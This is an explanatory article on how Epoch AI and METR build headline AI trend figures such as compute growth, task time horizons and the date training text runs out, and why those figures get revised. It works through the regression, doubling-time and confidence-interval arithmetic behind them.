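# Revisions and track record of trend projections published by AI measurement organizations

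## Who publishes AI trend figures and how a trend line becomes a headline number

An AI measurement organization is a body outside the AI developers that publishes measurements of what goes into AI systems or what the systems can do. Two of the best known, Epoch AI and METR, have both produced headline figures, meaning the one number or date from a study that other people repeat. Examples are the year in which developers run out of human-written text to train on, the yearly growth of the computing power behind new models, and the number of months in which the length of task that AI can complete doubles. Most of these figures come from drawing a straight line through points on a chart and extending it. Many of the later changes to the figures trace back to decisions about how to draw that line.

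### Epoch AI and METR

Epoch AI began in 2021 as a group of volunteers who collected data on hundreds of machine-learning models. According to Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI*, the success of their 2022 paper on training compute led them to found an organization and do the work at scale. According to its launch announcement, Epoch had seven founding members and aimed to improve forecasts of "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did. Its mission is now more neutral and puts data first. Its main database covers more than 3,200 models going back to 1950, and it keeps others on chips, data centers and test results. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists clients including the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the EU AI Office and the investment firm Bridgewater. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI are also clients, so Epoch does paid work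 for some of the companies whose models it measures. Most of its money comes from philanthropy. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given about $48 million since 2022.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) grew out of a team that Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI researcher, set up in 2022 inside the Alignment Research Center. It became a separate nonprofit in December 2023. METR tests whether AI models can carry out long tasks on their own, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and its best-known measure is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, in human expert working time, at which a fitted curve gives the model a stated chance of success, usually 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon has roughly even odds on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The horizon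 measures difficulty, though people regularly mistake it for how long the AI can keep working. The model may finish a two-hour task in ten minutes. METR accepts no funding from AI companies, though it uses free access to their models, and it earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. AI companies also read its work, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access.

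Other organizations republish these figures or build on them. Stanford's AI Index, a yearly statistical report on AI, has worked with Epoch on the cost of AI development. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, uses METR's time horizons in its forecasts of when AI will automate AI research. In turn, a METR researcher published a simplified version of the AI Futures Project's model, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). Epoch also did work for METR on a software engineering benchmark in 2025. Similar numbers from several of these groups may therefore not have been measured separately.

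### Tokens, FLOP and benchmarks

Language models process and generate text in tokens, each of which may be a whole word or part of one. An English token averages about three quarters of a word. Tokens are the usual unit for estimates of how much text exists or how much a model was trained on.

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication. During training, a computer repeatedly runs text through the model and adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output. Training compute is the total number of FLOP this takes. As a rule of thumb, training an ordinary language model takes six FLOP per parameter per token. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens. The rule therefore gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI lists 3.1 × 10²³ in its table of notable models.

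A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a rule for scoring the answers, used to compare different models. Benchmark scores are hard to use for long trends because they stop at 100%, and a test no longer separates the best models once they solve nearly all of it. METR's time horizon partly avoids this problem by restating results as hours of human work, which have no upper limit, although the supply of very long tasks is limited. Epoch combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

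### From data points to a headline

Epoch AI based its analysis of training compute since 2010 on its database, which then held a little over 2,700 models. It kept those that came out after 2010 and met one of its notability criteria, then dropped any with a missing date or training compute figure, which left 428. The last filter matters because the models whose compute outsiders can't estimate may well include some of the largest. GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 are on the list, for example, but GPT-5 isn't.

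The next step is to plot compute against release date. By Epoch's estimates, the image classifier AlexNet took 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train in 2012 and xAI's Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ in 2025, about a billion times as much. Because an ordinary axis would put nearly every earlier model at the bottom of the chart, the compute axis is logarithmic, meaning that each equal step upward multiplies compute by the same factor, such as ten. Compute that grows by a constant factor every year then appears as a straight line.

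Then comes the line itself:

log₁₀(compute) = a + b × (time in years)

Linear regression picks the intercept a and slope b that minimize the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. The slope gives the growth rate, since compute grows by a factor of 10ᵇ each year. Epoch's results table lists growth of 4.7x a year, which makes b about 0.67. The sentence that introduces the same chart has 4.4x, presumably because Epoch updated one and not the other. Over ten years, that difference compounds to nearly a factor of two.

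The last step is to extend the line to a chosen threshold. The number of years until the trend reaches it is log(threshold ÷ present value) ÷ log(yearly growth). For example, an arbitrary threshold of 10²⁹ FLOP is 200 times Grok 4's training compute. If the compute used in the largest training run grows 5x a year from Grok 4's release in July 2025, it reaches that threshold in 3.3 years, in late 2028. At 4x a year, it takes 3.8 years, until spring 2029. The earlier steps describe past data, but this date, the part most likely to be repeated, assumes that the past trend will continue.

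Some choices in fitting a trend barely change the headline number, while others change it greatly, and the start date probably matters most. When METR (2026) introduced TH1.1, the second version of its task set, it gave doubling times for three starting years. The time horizon doubled every 196 days from 2019, every 131 days from 2023, and every 89 days from 2024, which is yearly growth of 3.6x, 6.9x and 17x. The 2019 figure uses estimates from the first task set, TH1, for the oldest models. All three figures come from the same record, but the fastest rests on the fewest models because it covers the shortest period.

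An outlier changes the slope of a trend line most when it falls near either end of the date range. Epoch's table lists AlphaGo Lee, a Go-playing system from January 2016, at 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, the same figure as GPT-2 three years later. A line from AlexNet to Grok 4 rises 5.1x a year, while a line from AlphaGo Lee to Grok 4 rises 3.7x. Two points are too few to fit a trend, but a regression on a short run of record-holders can be similarly sensitive to its endpoints.

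The analyst's definition of the frontier determines which systems belong on the chart. AlphaGo was a frontier system by compute, but it drops out if the chart is restricted to language models. Epoch AI estimates that compute for frontier language models has grown roughly 5x a year since 2020, a little above the 4.7x for all notable models since 2010. METR fits its trend to models that were state of the art when they were released, which included 11 of the 14 it re-measured for TH1.1, and it can only choose from models it has tested. In May 2026, METR did not yet have a time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, and it warned readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models.

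### Growth per year and doubling time

Epoch tends to report growth per year and METR tends to report doubling times, the time in which an exponentially growing quantity doubles. Converting one into the other takes one line:

yearly growth = 2^(12 ÷ doubling time in months)

Yearly growth is 2 raised to the number of doublings in a year. METR's original doubling time of seven months gives 12 ÷ 7 = 1.71 doublings, and 2 to the power 1.71 is about 3.3, so horizons grew about 3.3x a year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November, and a doubling time of 3.6 months has been in circulation since then. That gives 3.33 doublings, or growth of about 10x a year. Conversely, the doubling time in months is 12 divided by the base-2 logarithm of yearly growth, so 5x growth corresponds to 12 ÷ 2.32, or about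 5.2 months.

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in three years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 months | 3.3x | 35x |
| 6 months | 4x | 64x |
| 5.2 months | 5x | 125x |
| 3.6 months | 10x | about 1,000x |

If two analysts agree on the size of today's largest training run, but one expects compute to grow 4x a year and the other 5x, their projections will differ by almost a factor of two after three years (64x against 125x). Such differences are harder to see in doubling times, because halving a doubling time squares the yearly growth factor. Shortening it from 7 months to 3.6, for example, looks like a twofold change but triples yearly growth, from about 3.3x to about 10x.

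Even careful publishers sometimes confuse doubling time with growth rate. When METR switched to TH1.1, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which it described as progress 20% more rapid. The doubling time became about 20% shorter, but that means 26% more doublings in a year, and yearly growth of 6.9x instead of the 4.6x implied by the old tasks. METR also rounds 196 days to seven months, although it is closer to six and a half, which lowers the implied yearly growth from 3.6x to 3.3x.

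### What the interval around a trend covers

Headline figures often come with a range, and the range is easy to over-read. Epoch's 4.7x a year has a 90% confidence interval of 4.3x to 5.2x, computed from the standard error of the slope: roughly, how much the slope would wobble if somebody drew a fresh set of models scattered around the same line. Anyone can rebuild it from two other numbers that Epoch AI gives, the 428 models and an R² of 0.60. R² is the share of the variation in (log) compute that release date accounts for. The formula is

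standard error = b × √[(1 − R²) ÷ (R² × (n − 2))]

which here comes to 0.67 × √[0.40 ÷ (0.60 × 426)], or about 0.027. A 90% interval extends 1.65 standard errors to either side of the slope, from 0.63 to 0.72, and that corresponds to growth between about 4.2x and 5.2x a year. The small mismatch with Epoch's lower bound is rounding.

Nothing else goes into the interval. It is narrow largely because 428 is a big number, and adding another 428 models from the same years would narrow it further without providing any information about 2028. The interval also doesn't show how much compute the next model will use. In June 2025 Google DeepMind released a weather model that took 9.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, and less than four weeks later xAI released Grok 4, which took about 50,000 times as much. The formula also treats every model as a separate piece of evidence, so NVIDIA's NVLM-X, NVLM-H and NVLM-D count three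 times, even though they came out on the same day with the same estimated compute. The interval is therefore probably a bit too narrow even for the past trend.

METR's intervals show how much its results depend on which tasks and test runs it happened to use. To calculate them, METR redraws its tasks, groups of related tasks and test runs at random, with repeats allowed, and measures how much the recomputed result varies, a method called bootstrapping. For the first task set, the doubling time from 2019 onward was 196 days, with an interval of 162 to 223. The same task set gave 109 days for models since 2024, far outside that interval. The two results don't contradict each other, because the interval assumes one straight line from 2019, while the 109-day figure comes from a line that starts later.

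METR's ranges leave out some sources of error. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) points out that METR treats the human completion time of each task as exactly known, when it often rests on a few attempts or a guess. Adding that uncertainty widened the intervals on individual horizons by 14%, and a systematic error as large as the spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor shifts the whole line on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope, and ErnestScribbler suggests one possible source, still untested, which is that METR may have timed stronger people on the harder tasks.

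Neither kind of interval includes the chance that the trend itself changes. Both are estimated by assuming a constant growth rate, so they don't account for a shortage of money or chips, or a better training method. Past data can't settle whether the trend will continue. METR fits an exponential because linear and hyperbolic growth matched its early data worse, and it sets aside the logistic curve, which rises and then levels off, because horizons have shown no sign of slowing. But it also notes that the early part of a logistic curve looks like an exponential, and that tiny differences in the data then produce very different estimates of the ceiling. For the coming years, Epoch's 4.3x to 5.2x is a 90% range only if compute stays on its current trend.

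## Measurements, conditional projections and forecasts, and why each gets revised

Epoch measured a rate of 4.7x a year for past models. A reader who extends that rate to 2030 is making a different claim, which can go wrong in different ways. A measurement describes what has already happened. A conditional projection states what follows if a stated trend or assumption continues to hold. A forecast states what its author expects to happen, all things considered, including the chance that the trend or assumption fails.

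Epoch and METR have published measurements, conditional projections and forecasts. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reported the measurement that "frontier AI time horizon has doubled approximately every seven months since 2019". *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) made the conditional projection that the stock of high-quality text "will almost surely be exhausted before 2027 if current trends continue". Epoch's website summary of that study, *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022), added a forecast: "we believe that there is about a 20% chance" that a lack of training data will significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040.

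METR's time horizon chart can contain a measurement, a conditional projection and a forecast at once. In January 2026 the highest measurement was for Claude Opus 4.5, at around five hours. Extending the trend since 2019 to the end of 2026 gives a conditional projection of somewhat less than 20 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, started from that line but suspected that the trend had sped up. Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th of about 40. The projection and the median forecast would look almost alike on the chart. By March, METR had put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and Cotra wrote that the forecasts already felt much too conservative. The same result would not make the conditional projection wrong, because it showed only what would happen if the pace since 2019 continued.

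The organizations don't consistently distinguish projections from forecasts. Epoch AI's *The future of AI* describes forecasting models that "project where AI is heading". Kwa and colleagues refer in a footnote to "our forecasts" of when AI will handle month-long tasks, then warn a few paragraphs later that real forecasts will have larger errors than their extrapolation.

### Can a conditional projection be wrong?

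When a projected date passes and nothing has happened, its publisher has a defence ready:

1. The publisher asserted only that X follows if the trend holds.
2. The trend did not hold.
3. So nothing that the publisher asserted has turned out to be false.

Demographers have used this defence for about 80 years. Keyfitz (1984), in *The Social and Political Context of Population Forecasting*, traces it to the 1940s, when birth rates rose unexpectedly and embarrassed the official agencies that had published estimates of future population. Demand was too strong for the agencies to stop publishing, but they didn't want people to conclude that all their statistics were equally bad. So somebody distinguished forecasts from projections, which only work out the consequences of stated assumptions, and this protected the agencies from blame. Users went on treating the numbers as forecasts, and Keyfitz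 calls the arrangement a useful fiction.

Readers want a projection to mean that the trend would have led to X had it continued, and its publisher presumably means this too. This claim can be false even if the trend breaks, and anyone can test it by redoing the calculation with better inputs. Defending a projection by pointing out that the trend broke is valid if "if A then B" is read as what logicians call the material conditional, which is true whenever A is false. But on that reading, Epoch could have written that text would run out in 2023 if trends continued, or in 2090, and both statements would be true once the trends broke. Because the defence works equally well for every date, it gives nobody a reason to publish one date over another.

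Villalobos and colleagues presented the Epoch study's projection as conditional in the web summary, but not in the sentence of the paper's abstract that gives a date. In the summary, they wrote that all their conclusions relied on "unrealistic assumptions", namely that trends in the use and production of data would continue and that nobody would find major improvements in data efficiency. In the abstract, they wrote that high-quality text would run out soon, "likely before 2026". An "if" appears two sentences later, but it applies to a possible slowdown in AI, not to the date.

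The claim that the trend broke needs its own evidence, and some of the evidence here suggests that growth sped up rather than slowed. The 2022 paper put the growth of language datasets at more than 50% a year. In April 2024 Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director and the paper's second author, put it at 200% a year, according to Quach's Semafor article *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?* (2024). Faster growth uses up a given stock of text sooner, so a slowdown in developers' demand for data could not explain why Epoch by then expected the text to run out later. Epoch expected a later date because it had changed its mind about which text was worth training on.

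A condition can also be too vague for anyone to tell whether it was met. "If current trends continue" doesn't specify a starting year or a tolerance. METR's doubling time, for example, is less than half as long when the trend line starts in 2024 as when it starts in 2019. If AI reaches month-long tasks years ahead of the 2019 line, one person can say the trend held because growth stayed exponential, and another can say it broke because the rate changed. A publisher that hasn't decided beforehand what counts as the trend continuing can choose the more flattering answer.

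When the trend has clearly broken, a conditional projection isn't refuted, but it hasn't passed a test either. If the event still happens on the projected date for some unrelated reason, the publisher deserves no credit for it.

### Invitations, intervals and bad inputs

The defence also leaves out how readers interpret a published date. Keyfitz describes how users of population figures reasoned that a census office wouldn't publish numbers nobody could use, and that it must have picked its assumptions because they were reasonable. That seems a fair inference, because a publisher can choose among any number of conditions, and readers can normally learn something from its choice. Keyfitz also counts growth rates and doubling times as implicit projections, because they suggest that the present rate will continue. By that standard, even METR's "every seven months" is an implicit projection.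 A publisher can discourage readers from extending the trend, and the word "unrealistic" does so about as bluntly as possible, but only for people who read that far.

Another objection is that anyone who gives a 90% interval for a date has put a probability on a future event, and that this is a forecast whatever they call it. This is right only if the probability takes account of the chance that the condition fails. Write C for the condition and X for the event happening by a given date:

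P(X) = P(X if C) × P(C) + P(X if not C) × P(not C)

Suppose an author thinks the trend has a 30% chance of holding, and gives X a 90% chance if it holds and a 20% chance if it doesn't. The author's forecast is then 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7, or 41%. The author can publish the 90% and believe the 41% without contradiction, as long as the 90% is published with the condition that the trend holds.

The interval that Kwa and colleagues give for when AI will be able to do month-long tasks is close to a purely conditional projection. It spans about two years, centred on mid-2029, and leaves out both future changes in the trend and doubts about whether METR's tasks resemble real work. They attribute most of their uncertainty to those two omissions. In Epoch's text study, Villalobos and colleagues used two methods, and for one of them they took the growth of datasets from an earlier projection of how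 much compute developers would be able to use. That projection had a wide range, which included spending of up to 1% of GDP. That range already contains judgments about what people will do, so the resulting interval is partly a forecast.

A conditional projection can also be wrong when its condition holds. Suppose training sets keep doubling every 15.8 months, the rate in the 2022 paper, but the stock of text turns out to be ten times as large as Epoch estimated. Ten times is 3.3 doublings, so the text would run out about 52 months later than projected, even though the trend held exactly.

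Demographers have studied how often each kind of failure happens. Keilman found that errors in the starting population explain the poor projections of Asia's age structure, while wrong assumptions about fertility and mortality explain those for Europe, Northern America, Oceania and the former Soviet Union. Bulatao's *Visible and Invisible Sources of Error in World Population Projections* divided the errors similarly, with slightly different shares from those in an earlier review, the National Research Council's *Beyond Six Billion* (2000). *Beyond Six Billion* calls accuracy "crucial" in a projection because governments plan with the numbers. Demographers, who first defended projections as conditional, now check them against what happened. AI trend projections can be checked too, though the scoring needs some way to account for the assumptions they depend on.

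### What Epoch published and what its staff believed

The text projection is a hard case because Epoch's staff doubted from the start that its consequences would follow. Their forecast gave a 20% chance that a shortage of data would significantly slow the growth of compute by 2040. This figure was the geometric mean of answers from a poll of some team members. A geometric mean leans toward low answers (for 5%, 20% and 80% it gives 20%, while an ordinary average gives 35%), so the forecast may slightly understate the typical worry.

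Epoch's later statements also played down the data shortage. When a reader asked about the text projection on its dashboard of AI trends, Epoch replied that staff had a soft consensus that data would probably not be a big obstacle compared with compute, because AI-generated text and better data efficiency would make up for the shortage. It added that this was more intuition than rigorous research. In April 2024 Stanford's AI Index repeated the old projection, and headlines followed about models running out of text that year. Sevilla told Quach that companies wouldn't really feel the shortage until at least the end of the decade.

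Strictly speaking, there is no contradiction, because a person can expect the stock of high-quality text to run out without expecting AI to slow down. It is also reasonable to publish a calculation whose assumptions one doubts, because it shows what would have to change. If datasets grow much faster than the supply of text, then either the growth stops, or developers learn to do more with less, or they find other data. Readers can also check the calculation in a way that they can't check a poll of colleagues.

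But most people cared about the date because it seemed to signal a slowdown, and Epoch's own view of that slowdown came in the last sentence of the web summary, well below the dates. That view would have been useful to them even if labelled as an intuition. It seems fair to say that Epoch disclosed what its staff believed, but that few readers were likely to notice. The 2024 replacement for the paper is clearer because its conclusion gives the projected dates, followed in the next paragraph by the expectation that developers will probably get past the bottleneck.

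Epoch AI has since examined whether a condition of its projections, continued growth in compute, is likely to hold. *What will AI look like in 2030?*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, considers possible obstacles such as shortages of data, electricity and money. It concludes that scaling is likely to continue and that extrapolating to 2030 is "a strong baseline prediction". This makes the projection a forecast, so Epoch could not defend it as merely conditional if scaling stopped in 2028.

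In January 2026, METR published a list of the time horizon's limitations by Thomas Kwa, the first author of the original paper (METR 2026). Kwa thinks many readers overstate the precision of the results and has no idea whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 is 3.5 hours or 6.5. But Kwa stands by the long-run doubling time and the 2030 date that a straight extrapolation gives for month-long tasks, and considers these the most important numbers. This is a stronger endorsement than Epoch's staff gave their 2022 dates, though Kwa does not go so far as to say that the trend will last.

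### Five reasons for a revision

A revision is any published change to an earlier figure. Most revisions to AI trend figures come from new data points, a changed definition or scope, a parameter updated after new research, a corrected mistake, or a change in the world. What a revision shows about the earlier work depends on its cause. Measurements and the projections built on them can be revised for most of the same reasons, but a change in the world doesn't make a correct measurement of the past wrong. Forecasts can also change because the forecasters have reconsidered.

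Of the reasons for a revision, new data points least suggest a mistake in the earlier estimate. Kwa and colleagues put the doubling time since 2019 at 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. METR ran newer models on the same set of tasks during 2025, and the figure became 196 days, which is well inside the interval and doesn't count against the earlier estimate. If new models had repeatedly pushed the figure outside its interval, the interval would have been too narrow. New models were not the only change, since the horizon of one older model, o3, also moved from about 110 minutes in the paper to 94 in METR's later table.

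When a definition or scope changes, the old and new figures measure slightly different things. For TH1.1, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53. As a result, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. METR acknowledged a "slight change in the quantity being estimated". The model itself had not changed, so the drop does not indicate a decline in ability, and the old figure may still be right for the old tasks. Such a revision does show how much the figure depended on choices about how to measure. In another example from METR, averaging human completion times with an ordinary mean instead of a geometric one would raise them by about 25%, though neither choice is a mistake. In practice, the causes of revision overlap. TH1.1 was also partly a correction, because some of the tasks that METR altered or removed had scoring errors or were easy to cheat on.

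Epoch changed its mind about text mostly by changing a parameter. Sevilla told Quach that Epoch had become less sure how much it matters to train only on high-quality text. The 2022 paper also estimated that low-quality text would last until some time between 2030 and 2050, although Quach writes that Epoch had at first considered only high-quality text. Sevilla's new expectation, that there would still be enough text five or six years after 2024, fits the older estimate for low-quality text well. So Epoch mainly changed which of its two estimates it took seriously. A revision like this shows that the headline figure depended on an uncertain assumption. It shows carelessness only if better evidence was available at the time, and Villalobos and colleagues had at least acknowledged the problem, writing in 2022 that people might find better ways to extract good text from poor sources.

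Only a correction shows that the earlier work was wrong by its own standards. In March, METR (2026) described a mistake in its model's regularization, the penalty that discourages extreme values when fitting a curve. Fixing it lowered the estimated time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or roughly a month of progress at the pace since 2024. This is small compared with the interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon, which ran from under two hours to more than 20 hours. Still, the mistake made recent progress look slightly faster than it was. The correction provides little evidence about METR's other choices or whether the trend will continue.

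The remaining cause of revision is a change in the world. If AI progress speeds up, a growth rate measured earlier can still be correct for its period, but a projection conditional on that rate continuing no longer applies, and a forecast that it would continue was wrong. Such a change is hard to establish because each of the other causes can also bend a trend line. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic's benchmark scores had begun to rise 1.9 times as fast. METR thought that AI had probably driven much of the gain, but it had no decisive evidence of the cause. Outsiders can do little to settle the question. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that had mattered most to METR's conclusions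 about risk.

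## When human-written training text will run out: the 2022 projection and its 2024 replacement

Epoch projects when AI developers will run out of human-written text by estimating when the largest training dataset will be as large as the total stock of such text. The largest dataset has roughly doubled every year, while the stock grows by a few percent a year. In 2022 Epoch expected developers to run out of high-quality text in about 2024. Two years later it moved the date to 2028, after raising its estimate of the usable stock about thirtyfold.

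### The 2022 model

Villalobos and colleagues measured the stock in words and estimated low-quality and high-quality text separately. For low-quality text they combined five methods, whose estimates ranged from 96 trillion words (based on Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages) to 146,000 trillion (all digitally recorded human speech). The combined median was 741 trillion words, and the top of its 90% interval was about a thousand times the bottom. They trusted the highest estimates least. As a guide, they suggested that one rich company such as Google could probably get 100 trillion words, and all the large technology companies together 1,000 trillion. Reaching 10,000 trillion would take a worldwide effort to record people's calls, messages and meetings.

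High-quality text meant text that had passed some test of usefulness, such as peer review or readers' upvotes. To estimate how much there was, the team looked at three well-known training datasets, which were about half scraped web text, with books, scientific papers, code and news making up most of the rest. The available books came to between 0.6 and 1.8 trillion words, papers to between 0.6 and 1 trillion, and public code to between 0.3 and 4.2 trillion. The team assumed that books, papers and code would make up 30% to 50% of any high-quality dataset and scaled up their total accordingly, which gave 9 trillion words, with a 90% interval of 4.6 to 17 trillion. This assumption turned out to matter a great deal, because it treated the mix in existing datasets as fixed, so a shortage of books and papers also limited how much web text developers could use.

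On the demand side, the largest dataset in October 2022 had about 2 trillion words, and dataset size had been doubling every 15.8 months, or growing 1.69x a year. The high-quality stock was growing 4% to 5% a year. A rough version of the calculation is then

years until the stock runs out = ln(9 ÷ 2) ÷ [ln(1.69) − ln(1.045)] ≈ 3.1

which leads to late 2025. Epoch's simulation, which drew its inputs from ranges, gave a median of mid-2024. The central values therefore don't reproduce the published date, and even the fastest dataset growth in Epoch's range only brings the rough calculation forward to the end of 2024. Perhaps the simulation started from a larger dataset.

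A second method replaced the past growth of datasets with a projection of training compute. For a given amount of compute, a developer can train a large model on little text or a smaller model on more. DeepMind's work on its Chinchilla model had found that the best results come from increasing both together, which makes the ideal dataset grow with the square root of compute. Villalobos and colleagues published these medians and 90% intervals for the year in which each stock would run out:

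| Stock | From past dataset growth | From projected compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High-quality text | 2024.5 [2023.5 to 2025.7] | 2024.1 [2023.2 to 2025.3] |
| Low-quality text | 2032.4 [2028.4 to 2039.2] | 2040.5 [2034.6 to 2048.9] |
| Images | 2046 [2037 to 2062.8] | 2038.8 [2032 to 2049.8] |

The two methods' close agreement on high-quality text is weak evidence that either is right. Datasets were already within a factor of five of the estimated stock, so the two growth paths had no time to diverge. For low-quality text, where the stock was several hundred times larger than the datasets, the projected dates differ by eight years. Both methods also used the same estimate of the stock, so an error in it would move both dates in the same direction.

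Epoch had spent less time on images and suggested treating its estimates of the image stock as lower bounds. The estimates also appear to contain an exponent error, since the median of 4.4 trillion images lies below its 90% interval of 8.1 to 23 trillion.

### The 2024 model and its effective stock

In *Position*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) replaced the separate stocks of high-quality and low-quality text with a single effective stock. They estimated this stock as usable public human-written text, measured in tokens and adjusted for quality and repeated use. They asked when the largest training datasets would reach the size of the whole supply of public human-written text.

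Villalobos and colleagues first estimated the size of Google's index. They chose 100 words, from common to rare, and looked up how many pages Google reported for each. They used a sample of web pages to find how often each word normally occurs, which let them estimate the total number of pages from each word's count. The median estimate was 250 billion pages. The method is rough. Google reports about twice as many results through its programming interface, which Epoch used, as on its ordinary website, and an earlier team that used the website got much lower totals.

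The indexed web came to about 510 trillion tokens. Epoch judged 10% to 40% of this good enough to train on, and allowed up to a fivefold increase for training on the same text repeatedly. With round values from inside those ranges,

510 trillion × 0.2 × 3 ≈ 300 trillion tokens

which is Epoch's central estimate. The 90% interval runs from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The effective stock is therefore larger than the amount of distinct usable text, which in this example is only about 100 trillion tokens.

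Epoch left private text out of its total, although it estimated that closed platforms such as Facebook and messaging services such as WhatsApp each hold about another 1,000 trillion tokens. Using people's messages would seriously violate their privacy and probably bring legal challenges, and competing companies control different parts of this text. Epoch also left out images and video, mainly because counting them would not have changed the result much.

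Epoch again estimated demand by combining past dataset growth with a projection from compute. Datasets had been growing by 0.38 orders of magnitude, or 2.4x, a year. Meta's Llama 3 had used 15 trillion tokens in April 2024, a twentieth of the effective stock. At 2.4x a year, datasets would grow twentyfold and reach the full stock in 3.4 years, in autumn 2027. On the same trend, a stock of 100 trillion tokens would run out in mid-2026, and one of 1,000 trillion in early 2029.

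The compute method gave a similar result. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that the stock was enough for a training run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which they expected in 2028. Their overall 80% interval was 2026 to 2032. In 2022, their 90% intervals for high-quality text had been only about two years wide. The new interval is about three times as wide despite its lower confidence level, so Epoch had both moved the date and become much less sure of it.

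### How overtraining moves the date

The 2028 date assumes that developers train the best possible model for a given amount of training compute. Developers often overtrain instead, which means training a smaller model on more text than the compute-optimal amount. For the same training compute, an overtrained model performs slightly worse but costs less to run.

The effect on the date follows from the rule that training takes six FLOP per parameter per token. If N is the number of parameters, D the number of tokens and r the number of tokens per parameter, then compute is C = 6ND and N = D ÷ r, so

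D = √(C × r ÷ 6)

A compute-optimal model is trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. Fivefold overtraining, which means five times that ratio, takes √5, or about 2.2, times as much text for the same compute. With compute growing 5x a year, the text needed also grows by a factor of √5 a year, so fivefold overtraining uses up the stock one year earlier. Hundredfold overtraining needs ten times as much text and uses up the stock almost three years earlier. This simple calculation matches Villalobos and colleagues, who put the date at 2027 for fivefold overtraining and 2025 for hundredfold.

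Their range came from a model of developers' profits in which demand depends on the quality and price of a model's output. Under one set of assumptions about demand, the compute-optimal amount of text was nearly the most profitable, while under another the most profitable amount was about 100 times as many tokens per parameter. They had no measurements to choose between these assumptions, but they knew that Meta had overtrained Llama 3-70B about tenfold. If the largest models had been overtrained as much, the 2028 date would have become late 2026 or early 2027. However, the largest Llama, released that July with 405 billion parameters, had about 40 tokens per parameter, twice the compute-optimal ratio, which would move the date by only five months. The 2028 figure was a reasonable choice for the biggest training runs, though calling it a median obscures how much it depends on commercial decisions.

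Overtraining, which uses up a given stock of text sooner, is easy to confuse with repeated training on the same text, which makes the stock last longer. Fortune (2024), for example, wrote that researchers could "overtrain" on the same sources several times.

After the text ran out, developers could still make progress by keeping the dataset fixed and making the model larger, which is called undertraining. Epoch estimates that this could give gains equivalent to as much as a hundredfold increase in compute, although achieving them would take 100 to 1,000 times more compute. Undertraining would keep progress going for another three to six years, at a declining rate.

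### Why thirty times more text bought only four years

Villalobos and colleagues attribute the later date to two research findings from 2023. One was that carefully filtered web text can train better models than books and papers do, which removed the reason for the 2022 projection's emphasis on those sources. Since the web has far more text, this raised the estimated stock about fivefold, from about 10 trillion tokens. The other was that developers can train on the same text several times with little loss, which raised the effective stock by another factor of two to five.

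These factors don't quite account for the 300 trillion tokens that Epoch published. Ten trillion times five is 50 trillion, and multiplying that by two to five gives 100 to 250 trillion. Rounding explains part of the gap. At 0.8 words per token, the 9 trillion words of 2022 are 11 trillion tokens, and the highest factors then give 280 trillion. Epoch's explanation gets the causes right, but its fivefold increase for web text is probably too low. If 10% to 40% of 510 trillion tokens are usable, the stock before any repetition is 51 to 204 trillion, which is five to twenty times the old figure.

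Because datasets grow exponentially, even a thirtyfold change in the stock moves the date by only a few years. The delay is the logarithm of the change in stock divided by the yearly growth in orders of magnitude:

delay = log₁₀(30) ÷ 0.38 ≈ 3.9 years

| Change in the stock | Factor | Delay at 2.4x a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filtered web text | 5x | 1.8 years |
| Repeated training | 2x to 5x | 0.8 to 1.8 years |
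| Both, as Epoch describes them | 10x to 25x | 2.6 to 3.7 years |
| From 10 to 300 trillion tokens | 30x | 3.9 years |

Doubling the stock of text delays the shortage by less than ten months. For the same reason, adding all private text would make little difference. It would bring the raw total to about 3,000 trillion tokens, but Epoch thought this would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half.

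The four-year shift is also the net result of two changes that partly cancelled out, because the 2022 paper had underestimated both the stock of text and the demand for it. At the paper's growth rate, thirty times more text would have lasted another 6.5 years, until about 2031. By 2024 Epoch had measured faster growth in demand, which shortened that extension by more than two and a half years.

Epoch AI has continued to revise its estimate of the growth rate. *AI in 2030*, the full report of the study that Google DeepMind commissioned, put it at 2.7x a year in September 2025, while Epoch's page on dataset sizes gives 3.7x. At 3.7x, the same thirtyfold increase in stock delays the projected date by only 2.6 years. The rates may differ because the trend lines include different models, but the difference affects the date more than another doubling of the stock would.

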